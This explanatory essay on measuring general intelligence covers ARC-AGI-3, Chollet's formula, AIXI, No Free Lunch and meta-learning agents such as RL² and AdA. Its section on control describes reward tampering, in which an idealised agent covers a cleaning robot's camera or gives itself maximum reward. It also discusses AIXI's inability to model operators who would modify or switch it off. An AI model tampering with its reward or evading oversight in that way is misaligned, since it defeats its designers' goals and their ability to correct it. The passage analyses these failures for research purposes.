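Astra's play is evidence of fast learning within each game. In the Provider Adapter it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It is unlikely to have used so few actions by blind trial and error. The result contradicted ARC Prize's expectation that even when AI eventually won, it would need many more actions than people. Astra also kept notes on a game's layout, the effect of each control and the moves still to make, in a compact notation that it invented as it played.

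This leaves open how unfamiliar the games were. ARC Prize had already found signs of training on its earlier puzzles. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it presented the grids as numbers and did not mention ARC or any colours. The model's reasoning still matched 3 and 6 to green and magenta, the colours that ARC uses for them. ARC Prize takes this as strong evidence that the model's training included a lot of ARC data.

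A developer can benefit from such training without access to the hidden puzzles. It can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeat this millions of times. In Chollet's formula, this raises P + E and lowers GD, even as the test score rises.

ARC-AGI-3 makes this harder. Only 25 of its 135 games are public, and the private ones are more difficult and use largely different rules. The designers also checked for pairs of games that were too similar, meaning that one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions. The private games were new to developers, but the format had been public since the preview of July 2025, so a developer could have trained a model on thousands of similar games. ARC Prize reported no sign of this in Astra's case, but it analyzed how Astra played,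 not what OpenAI had trained it on.

Astra used moves more efficiently than people did, but it cost more per game. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can use as much computing as its operator will pay for. Assuming the semi-private test set still had its original 55 games, Astra's best runs cost about $475 per game in the Standard harness and $340 in the Provider Adapter. Human testers received about $13 per game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

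Chollet's main formula also leaves out computation, because it concerns how well a system uses information. He treats efficiency in computation, time and energy separately. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots scores against cost for this reason. NVARC scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 to win a competition that allowed $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. ARC Prize's analysis of its 2025 competition reports that, on the same benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle and Poetiq's system scored 54% at $30 per puzzle. Poetiq's system therefore cost about 70 times as much per puzzle as NVARC's competition allowed, a difference that a ranking by score alone would not show.

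When Astra launched, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said people might look back on it as the model with which AGI was created. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It noted that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. A scientist choosing a research question may not know what would count as success, and the same experiment can give different results on different days.

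In 2019, Chollet raised the question of whether ARC results predict anything else. He hoped that a system with human-level results could learn a wide range of useful tasks from a few demonstrations, but called this highly speculative. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper credits the first two tests with detecting the arrival of reasoning models, which went on to power widely used coding agents. This is encouraging, but it is only one case. A more direct check would be to give several models unfamiliar jobs outside the games and see whether those that needed the fewest actions in ARC-AGI-3 also learned the jobs from the least experience.

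### Learning as what generality consists of

Learning is much more central to Chollet's approach than to the Levels of AGI table. A system ranks higher on his scale if it can handle less familiar tasks, and his formula does not count skills the system had at the start. When measuring a system's intelligence, he would subtract its knowledge of the world but not its built-in strategies for learning, because he considers those strategies to be the intelligence being measured. The foundation similarly defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

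This answer depends on Chollet's definition, and he accepts that other definitions may suit other purposes. An employer who needs a fixed set of jobs done, for example, may care only about breadth. Under Chollet's definition, a system can also learn well without being general. A network that quickly learns new mazes and nothing else is efficient over a narrow range of tasks, while a person is efficient over a very wide one. Both range and efficiency can grow by degrees, and a system becomes more general as it learns efficiently over a wider range. On Chollet's account, a system that hasn't learned to learn isn't general, so learning to learn can't be a stage that comes after generality.

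## AIXI: the theoretical limit of a universal agent

Chollet rejected universality as a goal because he thought a measure of intelligence needs a definite range of tasks. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter had taken the opposite approach in 2000, when he introduced AIXI, a mathematical description of an agent that can act in any environment a computer could simulate. No computer can run AIXI, so it is useful mainly as an upper limit. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter and Legg co-wrote, uses it to bound how intelligent any machine could become.

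### How AIXI chooses an action

AIXI interacts with its environment in cycles. In each cycle the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number. In noughts and crosses, for example, the reward might be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over its lifetime, but it starts without knowing the rules. It proceeds as follows:

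1. It treats every computable environment as a possible description of the world. These are all the sets of rules that a program could simulate, including rules that involve chance.
2. It gives each environment a starting weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight.
3. After each cycle, it multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that the environment gave to what just happened.
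4. For each possible action, it averages the future reward it expects across all the environments, using the current weights and assuming that it will also choose well later. It takes the action with the highest average.

In symbols, roughly as *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) writes it, the choice is

a_t = argmax_a Q_ξ(h, a), where ξ = Σ_ν 2^(−K(ν)) ν

Here h is the history of actions, observations and rewards so far, ν is one possible environment, and ξ is the weighted mixture of all possible environments. Q_ξ(h, a) is the future reward that the mixture predicts if the agent takes action a now and acts optimally afterwards.

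Suppose only two environments are still plausible, with K equal to 2 and 5 bits. Their starting weights are 1/4 and 1/32, so the simpler one is eight times as likely. The agent then sees something that had a 10% chance in the simple environment and a 100% chance in the complex one. The weights become 0.025 and 0.031, or 44% and 56% of the total. If the left button gives a reward of 1 in the simple environment and 0 in the complex one, and the right button gives 0.2 and 0.9, the expected reward is 0.44 for the left button and 0.59 for the right, so AIXI presses the right button.

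The preference for short programs is a version of Occam's razor, the principle of favoring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, illustrate it with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people expect 10 next, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers, and its fifth value is 58. A sensible guess can still turn out badly. In another of their examples, a player is offered a row of $10 notes one at a time and keeps each by saying "yes", but the questioner shoots anyone who says "yes" to the thirteenth. Saying "yes" was still intelligent, given what the player knew.

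AIXI needs no separate rule for exploration. It tries unfamiliar actions only when the information is likely to bring more reward later. It also has no separate outer loop for learning to learn. It treats a series of a thousand mazes as one long environment, and what it learns about mazes in general from the early ones changes the weights it uses in the later ones. For an ideal learner, at least, learning to learn is therefore learning over a longer period rather than a further stage.

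### A score for any agent

Legg and Hutter turned the same ingredients into a measure of intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ_{μ∈E} 2^(−K(μ)) V_μ^π

- Υ(π), pronounced "upsilon", is the universal intelligence of the agent π.
- E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward stays within a fixed limit.
- μ is one environment in that set.
- K(μ) is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the reference machine.
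- V_μ^π is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.

A string of a trillion zeros has low Kolmogorov complexity because a short program can print it, while a long random string usually can't be printed by any program much shorter than itself.

The table applies the formula to an invented world of three environments, with rewards from 0 to 1.

| Agent | Reward at K = 2 (weight 1/4) | Reward at K = 3 (weight 1/8) | Reward at K = 5 (weight 1/32) | Score |
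|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 |
| Generalist | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.244 |

The specialist narrowly wins because its one environment is the simplest. If it had specialised in the most complex environment instead, it would have scored only 0.031. The full measure includes infinitely many environments, and a program that describes chess is fairly long, so Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue would score very low. They rank it below a crude learner that can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment. This learner records which action has earned the best reward after each observation, repeats that action 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random.

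The weights depend on an environment's complexity, not its difficulty. A very complex environment can be easy, for example if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter also leave open whether people would score well, since much of the human brain is specialised for our senses.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Suppose a different reference machine swaps the first two complexities in the table, so that the specialist's environment takes 3 bits to describe and the other takes 2. The specialist's score falls to 0.125 while the generalist's stays at 0.244, so the generalist now ranks above the specialist, although neither agent has changed.

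Such changes are limited. A program for one machine also runs on another if it comes with a translator, so K can rise by at most the translator's length. But a 10-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Legg and Hutter expected the choice between simple reference machines to make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents.

Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a bad choice of reference machine can make AIXI perform poorly. They constructed a machine that gives a high starting weight to a world in which any departure from some fixed policy (a rule that specifies what to do after any history) brings zero reward forever. While AIXI follows the policy, it sees exactly what it would see in an ordinary world, so the evidence never lowers the weight of the first world relative to the ordinary one. AIXI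 departs from the policy only if it expects almost no reward from continuing. If the policy predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, this AIXI gets a third of the bits right, which is worse than random guessing.

They drew several conclusions about the measure:

- An AIXI built on one machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when another machine sets the weights.
- For any policy that a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, some reference machine rates it arbitrarily close to the maximum.
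- Every agent is "Pareto optimal", meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in one.

The last result undermines a claim in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), which counts this property among the senses in which AIXI is optimal. AIXI has the property, but so does an agent that never responds to its environment. AIXI is still optimal in the sense that it has the highest expected reward when the same reference machine sets both its starting weights and the scoring. Leike and Hutter therefore call AIXI a relative theory of intelligence.

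They regard their rigged machines as unnatural, but such machines are hard to exclude. One proposal is to accept only machines that can imitate a standard one with a short translator. Someone still has to choose the standard, though, and a machine rigged so that AIXI obeys until its expected reward falls below 1% needs a translator of only 7 bits. Forcing the agent to explore more makes it depend less on the starting weights, but it must then sometimes take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

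*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the weights. A buyer or regulator may have a similar objection, because a task can matter a great deal to people and still take a long program to describe.

### Why no computer can run AIXI

A computer could confirm that a 100-bit program is the shortest description of an environment only by ruling out every shorter program. Some of those would still be running, and no general procedure can determine whether a program will ever finish. This is the halting problem, and it makes K, the length of the shortest description, impossible to compute in general. Even if K were known, looking ahead would take far too long. With 10 actions and 10 responses available in each cycle, there are 10⁴⁰ possible futures over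 20 cycles.

*A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) describes a version of AIXI by Hutter that limits the length and running time of the programs it considers. Genewein and colleagues report that some approximations are guaranteed to improve with more computing, but that brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it to improve steadily. They mention a more sophisticated algorithm that Joel Veness and others published in 2011, but still call practical methods that scale "elusive". They compare AIXI to thermodynamics, which explains the limits of engines but not how to build one. *A Model-Free Universal AI* proposes an alternative agent that predicts its future reward directly instead of modelling whole environments. Some researchers also interpret the training of large neural networks as a rough approximation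 of universal prediction.

Like AIXI, the universal intelligence measure cannot be computed. Legg and Hutter suggested testing a system in a large sample of randomly generated programs and replacing Kolmogorov complexity (K) with a measure that also counts running time. Legg and Veness (2011) set out to build such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, but acknowledged that turning the definition into a practical test is not straightforward.

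A related test, the C-Test, has produced usable results with people. Test-takers supply the missing item in sequences of known complexity, such as a, a, z, c, y, e, x, _. The answer is g, because every second letter moves two places forward in the alphabet. Legg and Hutter's main criticism is that test-takers only predict and never have to act on the environment.

### What the theory implies for control

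AIXI maximises the number it receives as a reward, whatever its designers meant that number to represent. Suppose a cleaning robot gets its reward from a camera that checks the floor for dust. AIXI considers every computable world, including one in which covering the camera brings the maximum reward. Once the evidence favoured that world, AIXI would cover the camera. Researchers call this reward tampering, but it would count as success under the Legg–Hutter measure because V contains only the reward.

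Legg and Hutter acknowledge a version of the problem, writing that if the agent had complete control over its rewards, the perfect agent could "simply give itself constant maximum reward", much as a person might take drugs. They suggest that a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the world and rewards the agent, but they leave this system inside the environment for simplicity. A separate system would help only as long as the agent could not interfere with it.

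*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows how AIXI could maximise a utility function instead of a reward signal. The function assigns a value to each possible history of the agent's actions and observations, and it must be continuous to guarantee that a best policy exists. This would let designers specify more directly what they want. But the value still depends only on the history, and a robot that fools its own camera could produce the same observations as one that cleans the floor.

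AIXI also cannot represent itself as part of the world. It considers only computable environments, and AIXI is not computable, so none of those environments contains AIXI. It can learn that certain actions are followed by no further rewards, but it cannot represent the fact that a machine in the world is carrying out its own reasoning. The theory is therefore a poor guide to how an agent would respond to an operator who wants to inspect, modify or switch off that machine. AIXI also cannot correctly model a second AIXI. Genewein and colleagues report that a 2025 extension addresses both problems by letting the agent reason about environments that contain other universal agents.

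Leike and Hutter's rigged machine could be seen as a method of control, since it makes even an ideal planner follow a policy that someone else chose. But the planner then does no better than that policy, and it stops following the policy if it expects almost no reward from doing so. The method also depends on a false belief that the planner never tests.

### What No Free Lunch rules out

Critics of general intelligence often cite the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It concerns algorithms that look for good options by checking them one at a time, without repeats. For any two such algorithms a₁ and a₂,

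Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₂)

Here f assigns a value to each option, m is the number of options checked, and d is the sequence of values found. The sum covers every possible function f from a finite set of options to a finite set of values, all weighted equally. Averaged over all these functions, no algorithm beats any other, even one that searches at random.

For example, if each of three boxes may or may not contain a prize, there are eight possible arrangements. When all eight are equally likely, opening one box reveals nothing about the others, so every order of opening does equally well. If the left and middle boxes always match, only four arrangements remain. Opening the left and right boxes then finds at least one prize in three of the four, while opening the left and middle boxes does so in only two.

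The theorem therefore rules out an algorithm that is better than the rest when all possible problems are weighted equally. It still allows one that is better across all problems that have some pattern, or a single system that does most human work. Legg and Hutter note that the theorem does not apply to their measure, because they give simple environments more weight. They concede that some other theorem might limit how well computable agents can score, but in 2007 they knew of none.

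### The LeCun–Hassabis dispute

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. For example, he said that people play chess badly compared with computers because they cannot remember enough branches of the game. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports the exchange that followed.

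Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the tasks it learns. But he argued that a general system can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, because brains and AI foundation models are approximate Turing machines. (A Turing machine is an idealised computer that can carry out any computation.) He also found it remarkable that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess.

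LeCun's chess example shows that people lack peak skill at chess, but it doesn't show how broad their abilities are. Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines is also weak, because it would make an ordinary laptop general too. With enough memory, a laptop can run any program it is given, but Friedberg's early learning scheme showed that a machine that can run the right program may still be unable to find it from experience. The invention of chess is better evidence of human breadth, since it shows what people have done outside the conditions in which they evolved.

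### Replacing generality with speed of adaptation

LeCun and three co-authors developed his side of the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They deny confusing universal intelligence with general intelligence. They take universal intelligence to mean acting well in all computable environments, and general intelligence, in Hassabis's sense, to mean the ability to adapt to any computable task. People can do neither, they claim, because even if a brain is roughly a Turing machine, its memory, time and attention are finite, so it can handle only a tiny fraction of possible functions.

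That is true of every physical system, so it doesn't distinguish a person from a chess computer. Most of the missing functions are also of no interest. There are 2^1,048,576 ways to assign "yes" or "no" to every string of 20 binary digits, and nearly all of them have no pattern, so a learner could only memorise the answers.

The paper is more useful on definitions. It sorts definitions of AGI by whether a system must already be able to *do* tasks or must be able to *learn* them, and by which tasks count:

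- anything at all
- anything important
- anything humans can do
- anything important that humans can do

Goldfeder and colleagues require a definition to be feasible, consistent and possible to assess. They reject human-centred definitions, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, as inconsistent, because human abilities are not truly general. They also reject OpenAI's definition as impossible to assess, because testers would need an ever-growing set of tasks.

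They call Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible because no finite system can do well in every computable environment, and say it emphasises ability over adaptability. Neither criticism is convincing. A scale can be useful even if nothing reaches the top. The definition also accounts for adaptability, because an agent that does not know in advance which environment it faces can score well only by learning quickly.

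In place of AGI, they propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), a system that could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans cannot. They would measure progress by how quickly the system acquires new skills. They expect self-supervised learning (training on unlabelled data) to help, along with models that predict how the world will change, but SAI does not require any particular design.

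Goldfeder and colleagues support specialisation partly with No Free Lunch and partly with an argument about resources. If a system divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks, each task's share approaches zero. The resource argument does not follow from the theorem, and it assumes that effort spent on one task does nothing for another. They accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks have something in common and can hurt when they compete. Their main example of successful specialisation is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and they doubt that a system that also folded laundry would match it. Evidence from the earlier cases is mixed, since Gato lost to a specialist at Atari but GPT-3 beat specialists on one trivia test.

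In the invented example, measuring speed of adaptation would reveal System C's strength, which a list of existing skills misses. But speed has to be measured in some unit, such as examples or computing, and Chollet's objection to simply counting examples applies here too. The proposal also still involves breadth, because "any task humans can do" is a very wide range, and testers would have to sample tasks from the same ever-growing set that the paper objects to in OpenAI's definition.

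*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that a claim of generality has no definite meaning until it specifies the tasks, how often each occurs, how to score them and what resources the system may use. Majumdar also argues that no computer program can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is general in the specified sense. Testers can still estimate a system's performance by sampling from the specified tasks. They cannot yet do this for SAI, because Goldfeder and colleagues leave open what makes a task useful and who decides.

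## RL² and AdA: agents trained to learn within a task

AIXI would learn quickly in almost any environment, but no computer can run it. In November 2016 two research teams described a more practical way to build a fast learner. They trained a neural network on a set of related tasks until it could learn a new task of the same kind by trial and error, with its weights frozen. In 2023 DeepMind scaled up this method with an agent called AdA, which learned unfamiliar tasks in a simulated 3D world within minutes.

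### Rewarding the whole learning process

Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts an agent so that it earns more reward at a task. In this kind of meta-learning the agent gets several attempts at each task, and training adjusts it to earn more over all of them together, including the clumsy first ones. Apart from a discount that makes later rewards count slightly less, the objective is to maximise

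J(θ) = E_{M∼ρ} [R₁ + R₂ + … + R_n]

- ρ is the task distribution, and M is one task drawn from it.
- n is the number of attempts that the agent gets at M.
- R₁ to R_n are the rewards from those attempts.
- θ is the network's weights, which stay the same during all n attempts.
- E is the average over tasks and over chance events within them.

The weights can't change between attempts, so the agent can improve only by remembering something from the earlier ones.

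In *RL²* (2016), Duan, Schulman and colleagues used a recurrent network, which carries a list of numbers called its internal state from one step to the next. At each step the network receives what the agent observes, its last action, the reward that followed, and a signal if the attempt has ended. The state carries over from one attempt to the next and resets only when a new task begins. The name refers to using reinforcement learning (RL) to produce a reinforcement learning algorithm. A slow, ordinary RL algorithm adjusts the network's weights, and the fast algorithm this produces runs in the network's changing state.

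In one experiment, the tasks were small mazes that the agent saw from the inside, each with a target in a random place. The agent got two attempts at each maze. It earned 1 for reaching the target and lost 0.04 for every step, so the best plan was to search efficiently the first time and go straight to the target the second time. Searching from scratch twice would earn less in total, so training favoured networks that remembered the target's position. Exploration earned no separate reward. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the work leading to AdA, explains that agents need to explore because training maximises their total reward across attempts.

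On 1,000 new mazes, the average successful path fell from 52 steps in the first attempt to 39 in the second. Duan and colleagues also gave the agent three more attempts than it had in training, and its paths in those stayed at about 43 steps. In larger mazes than it had trained on, the average fell from 180 steps to 152, but the second path was longer than the first in 29% of them, compared with 8% of the small mazes. The agent sometimes forgot where the target was and searched again. These figures come from the best of several training runs, whose results varied greatly with the random starting weights.

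The team also tested RL² on bandit problems, named after slot machines. The agent faces several levers, each with an unknown chance of giving a reward of 1, and must decide how long to try different levers before settling on one. Researchers have designed good methods for this by hand, including the Gittins index, which is theoretically optimal for an endless game in which later rewards count for less.

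| Game | Random choice | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 levers, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 levers, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 levers, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

RL² can slightly beat the Gittins index in short games because the index assumes games that never end, and because the team had to approximate it. RL² fell behind in the longest game. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins method, and it matched that method's score. The network could therefore represent a better strategy than the outer loop had found.

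The other team, at DeepMind, ran a useful check. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained a network with only 48 recurrent units on 20,000 two-lever games and then froze its weights. On new games it did better than two standard methods, though worse than the Gittins index. When they trained it without telling it the reward from its last pull, its performance was no better than chance. The improvement within a game therefore came from feedback in that game. (The results are averages over the best five of 100 training configurations, which the team picked using a separate set of games.)

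A learned method can also exploit regularities that a general one ignores. In some of the DeepMind games, the two levers' chances of reward always added up to 1, so pulling either lever gave information about both. Standard bandit methods treat the levers as unrelated, so they need extra pulls to estimate each chance separately.

Chelsea Finn and colleagues introduced model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) in 2017. It learns good starting weights, then adapts them to each new task by ordinary gradient descent. MAML uses a human-designed rule to learn within a task, whereas RL² learns that rule too and applies it without changing its weights.

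### How training tasks become expectations

Coin tosses illustrate what a network trained this way learns to expect. For each training sequence, the software picks a coin with an unknown bias (its probability of heads) and tosses it ten times. The network must predict each toss from the ones before. Suppose the biases are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a new coin has given 7 heads in 9 tosses.

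A coin with bias p gives any particular sequence of 7 heads and 2 tails with probability p⁷(1 − p)². Weighting each possible bias by this figure gives the chance that the next toss is heads:

∫ p⁸(1 − p)² dp / ∫ p⁷(1 − p)² dp = 8/11, with both integrals from 0 to 1

Among training sequences that began with 7 heads in 9 tosses, about 73% continued with heads. The training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the actual result, and its average is lowest when the prediction equals this frequency. The network therefore only has to learn how often such sequences continued with heads, and doesn't have to calculate an integral.

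If the training coins all had biases between 0.4 and 0.6, the same integrals over that range give 0.53. An ideal learner would still update on evidence, but no run of heads could push its prediction above 0.6, because no coin in training had a higher bias. After 700 heads in 900 tosses, an ideal learner trained on the first population would predict 0.78, while one trained on the second would still predict just below 0.6.

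Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, showed that this holds in general. The strategy with the lowest average loss gives each sequence x the probability

π*(x) = Σ_ν w_ν ν(x)

Here ν is a possible task, ν(x) is the probability of the sequence under that task, and w_ν is how often the task occurs in training. This is Bayesian prediction, and it has the same form as AIXI's mixture ξ, except that AIXI's weights come from program length. In meta-learning, developers set the weights by choosing the training tasks.

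According to *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023), a real network reaches this ideal only if it is flexible enough to represent the best strategy and the training procedure finds that strategy.

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested how close meta-trained networks get to optimal behaviour. They used ten prediction tasks and four two-lever bandits, all simple enough to work out the optimal answers. After training, the networks' predictions were almost indistinguishable from the optimal ones, and their bandit rewards were nearly optimal. Separate training runs began differently but converged on similar behaviour.

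The team also examined the networks' internal states. In the simplest bandit, an optimal player needs to remember only the number of wins and losses for each lever. The researchers trained a second network to translate the optimal player's memory into the trained network's internal state, and a third to translate the other way. They then checked whether the translated states led to the right outputs. This worked well in both directions, which suggests that the networks were keeping something equivalent to the same counts. The matching outputs are stronger evidence than the matching states, because the states often matched about as well for untrained networks. These results cover only games of 20 steps, and for most larger problems nobody can calculate the optimal strategy for comparison.

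### AdA's world of hidden rules

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team applied the method to a far larger range of tasks. Its Adaptive Agent, or AdA, moves around simulated landscapes containing cubes, spheres, pyramids and walls in three colours. Each task has a goal, such as holding a black cube, and the agent earns reward for as long as the goal is met.

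Many tasks also have production rules, which replace some objects with others. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might make both vanish and a purple cube appear. The software can hide all or part of a rule, so the agent has to experiment. Some rules are dead ends that destroy an object the agent needs. There are more than 10⁴⁰ possible combinations of goals and rules, from which the team sampled a pool of 25 billion tasks for the main single-player agent.

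Each attempt lasted 10 to 40 seconds, and AdA kept its memory when the world reset afterward. In training, AdA got one to six attempts at each task. Its memory was a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, which can access stored records of earlier moments. A plain recurrent network like the one in RL² failed to adapt in this world, although adding a similar mechanism recovered most of the transformer's performance.

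Most randomly chosen tasks are too hard or too easy to teach the agent much, so the team tried two ways of choosing them:

- The first compares AdA's score on a new task with that of an agent that does nothing, and keeps the task only if the two scores meet certain conditions.
- The second keeps an archive of the tasks on which AdA seems to fall furthest short of what it could achieve, and replaces them as it improves.

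Both methods did much better than choosing tasks at random, and the one that used an archive did best, especially when AdA had many attempts. The chosen tasks became harder over time, although neither method selected for difficulty directly.

The number and variety of training tasks also mattered. Agents trained on the pool of 25 billion tasks did better on new tasks than agents of the same size trained on 200 million. In another comparison, the team kept the number of tasks the same but replaced the varied landscapes with a single empty room. With the empty room, performance fell once networks grew beyond a certain size, while with the varied landscapes it kept improving as they grew. The number of tasks is therefore a poor measure of a training set's variety.

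### AdA and people

The team tested AdA on 1,000 tasks sampled in the same way as the training tasks but not used in training. Extra attempts raised its score on more than 80% of them. The team also wrote 30 single-player tasks by hand to cover situations that people find intuitive, and recruited 100 people to play them. Each person first practised on 23 other tasks to learn the controls and the rules of the world.

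People can't erase their memory of a task, so each player tried a given task under only one of five conditions: one, two, three, five or eight attempts. On average, about 19 people played each task under each condition. Both AdA and the people scored higher with more attempts, and AdA's scores rose at least as steeply, particularly over the first few attempts.

In one task, the player has to hold a black cube, but none exists at the start. One hidden rule creates the cube, and another destroys the objects needed to make it. AdA tried different combinations in its early attempts. Once it found the right combination, it gathered the objects more directly. With eight attempts, it came close to the score of a version of itself trained on the test tasks.

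This supports the claim that AdA adapted on a human timescale, but only for the inner loop. The outer loop ran for 100 billion steps, or more than a century of play at the simulation's 30 frames a second. The human players also had a lifetime of other experience. Absolute scores are hard to compare because players reported lag and some tasks required very precise control. AdA could solve one crowded assembly task that people could not, probably because of these control problems.

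The failures show more clearly what AdA had learned:

- In the Spacer Tool task, touching either of two objects destroys it, so the player has to push them together with a third. People solved this and AdA did not. Using one object to push another was extremely rare in its training.
- AdA stopped improving after 13 attempts. When the team trained it with up to 24 attempts and gave it a longer memory, it continued to adapt for over half an hour.
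- AdA scored the same on its first attempt whether it had one attempt or eight, although it could see how many remained. A player with eight attempts might do better to spend the first one exploring. The team notes that this may not help in these tasks, or that training may have discouraged it by rewarding every attempt.
- Watching a demonstration improved AdA's later scores, although it could not copy the demonstration perfectly. Human demonstrations did not overcome the limits set by its training tasks.

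Giving AdA the Spacer Tool task is like giving a coin with a bias of 0.78 to a learner that has only seen biases up to 0.6. The solution was possible in AdA's training but so rare that there was little reason to learn it. AdA learned flexibly within its world, but these tests don't show that it could learn outside it.

### Learning from examples or recognising a task

GPT-3's developers left open whether the model learned a task from the examples in its input or recognized one from its training. Experiments have since produced both effects in small transformers, depending on how many different tasks each was trained on.

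Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, made thousands of tasks from one collection of handwritten digits. For each task they scrambled the pixels by a fixed random formula and shuffled the labels, so that every "3" might count as an "8". The network saw a series of scrambled images with their labels and had to predict the label of the next one. Its behaviour went through three phases as the number of training tasks grew:

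| Phase | Tasks from training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | Accurate at once, with no gain from examples | No gain |
| Task identification | Improves with examples | No gain |
| General learning | Improves with examples | Improves with examples |

The network learned a general procedure only when it was large enough and had trained on at least 8,192 tasks. That procedure then also worked to some extent on other image collections. The next table gives the accuracy of a network trained only on scrambled digits, measured on the hundredth image after 99 labelled examples. Guessing would give about 10%.

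| Method | Digits | Clothing | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer, with weights fixed | 74% | 62% | 19% |
| Ordinary gradient descent | 70% | 51% | 15% |
| MAML | 54% | 48% | 17% |
| A method with more structure built in | 79% | 68% | 24% |

With so few examples, the transformer learned faster than gradient descent, a method people designed to work on any such data. It did worse than the method with more built-in structure, and it learned little from photographs. Memory seems to have limited learning more than the number of weights did, since an older type of recurrent network, which stores much less of its input, reached only 25% on digits.

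In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) used a problem whose best answers are known. Each task has a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The network sees pairs (x, y), where y is the sum of the eight numbers in x, weighted by w, plus noise. It then has to predict y for a new x. The team trained networks on a fixed set of M lists and tested them on new lists.

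There are two sensible ways to make the prediction. A learner that relies on recall assumes that w is one of the M lists from training and averages them according to how well they fit the examples. A learner that uses ridge regression, a standard statistical method, allows w to be anything but prefers smaller numbers. A version with a single number shows the difference. Suppose training used only w = 1 and w = 3, and the examples in a new task are (1, 5) and (2, 10). The true w is 5. With the noise level from the experiment, recall settles on 3, the better of the two values it knows, while ridge regression gives

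ŵ = (1×5 + 2×10) / (1² + 2² + 0.25) ≈ 4.76

For x = 3, recall therefore predicts 9 and ridge regression about 14.3, close to the true 15.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved as if it were recalling those tasks, doing very well on familiar tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, its behaviour moved towards ridge regression, with a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Extra training data from the same tasks made the network rely more on recall below this threshold, but made it better at new tasks above it.

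This result complicates the Bayesian account. Recalling tasks from the list always gives the lowest training loss, because every training task is on it. Above the threshold, the network does well on new tasks because it fails to reach that optimum. Mikulik and colleagues could not have seen this effect, because they drew their tasks from a continuous range with no list to memorise.

The threshold rose with the size of the network and the number of hidden values, and fell with a training method that discourages large weights. For a smaller network it was about 3,000 tasks. Nobody knows how to count the tasks in a large body of text, so these figures can't be used to determine which language models learn from examples and which only recognise familiar tasks. The results do show that in-context learning of new tasks is possible, and that improvement with examples is not enough to prove it, since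 a network that only recognises familiar tasks improves too.

### Training on the output of random programs

If more varied training tasks produce more general learning, the extreme case is to train on every pattern a computer can generate. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024) took a step towards this by training networks to predict the output of programs run on a universal Turing machine, with limits on program length and running time. They aimed to approximate Solomonoff induction, the prediction method on which AIXI is based. They concluded that such data is valuable for meta-learning and can teach networks universal prediction strategies.

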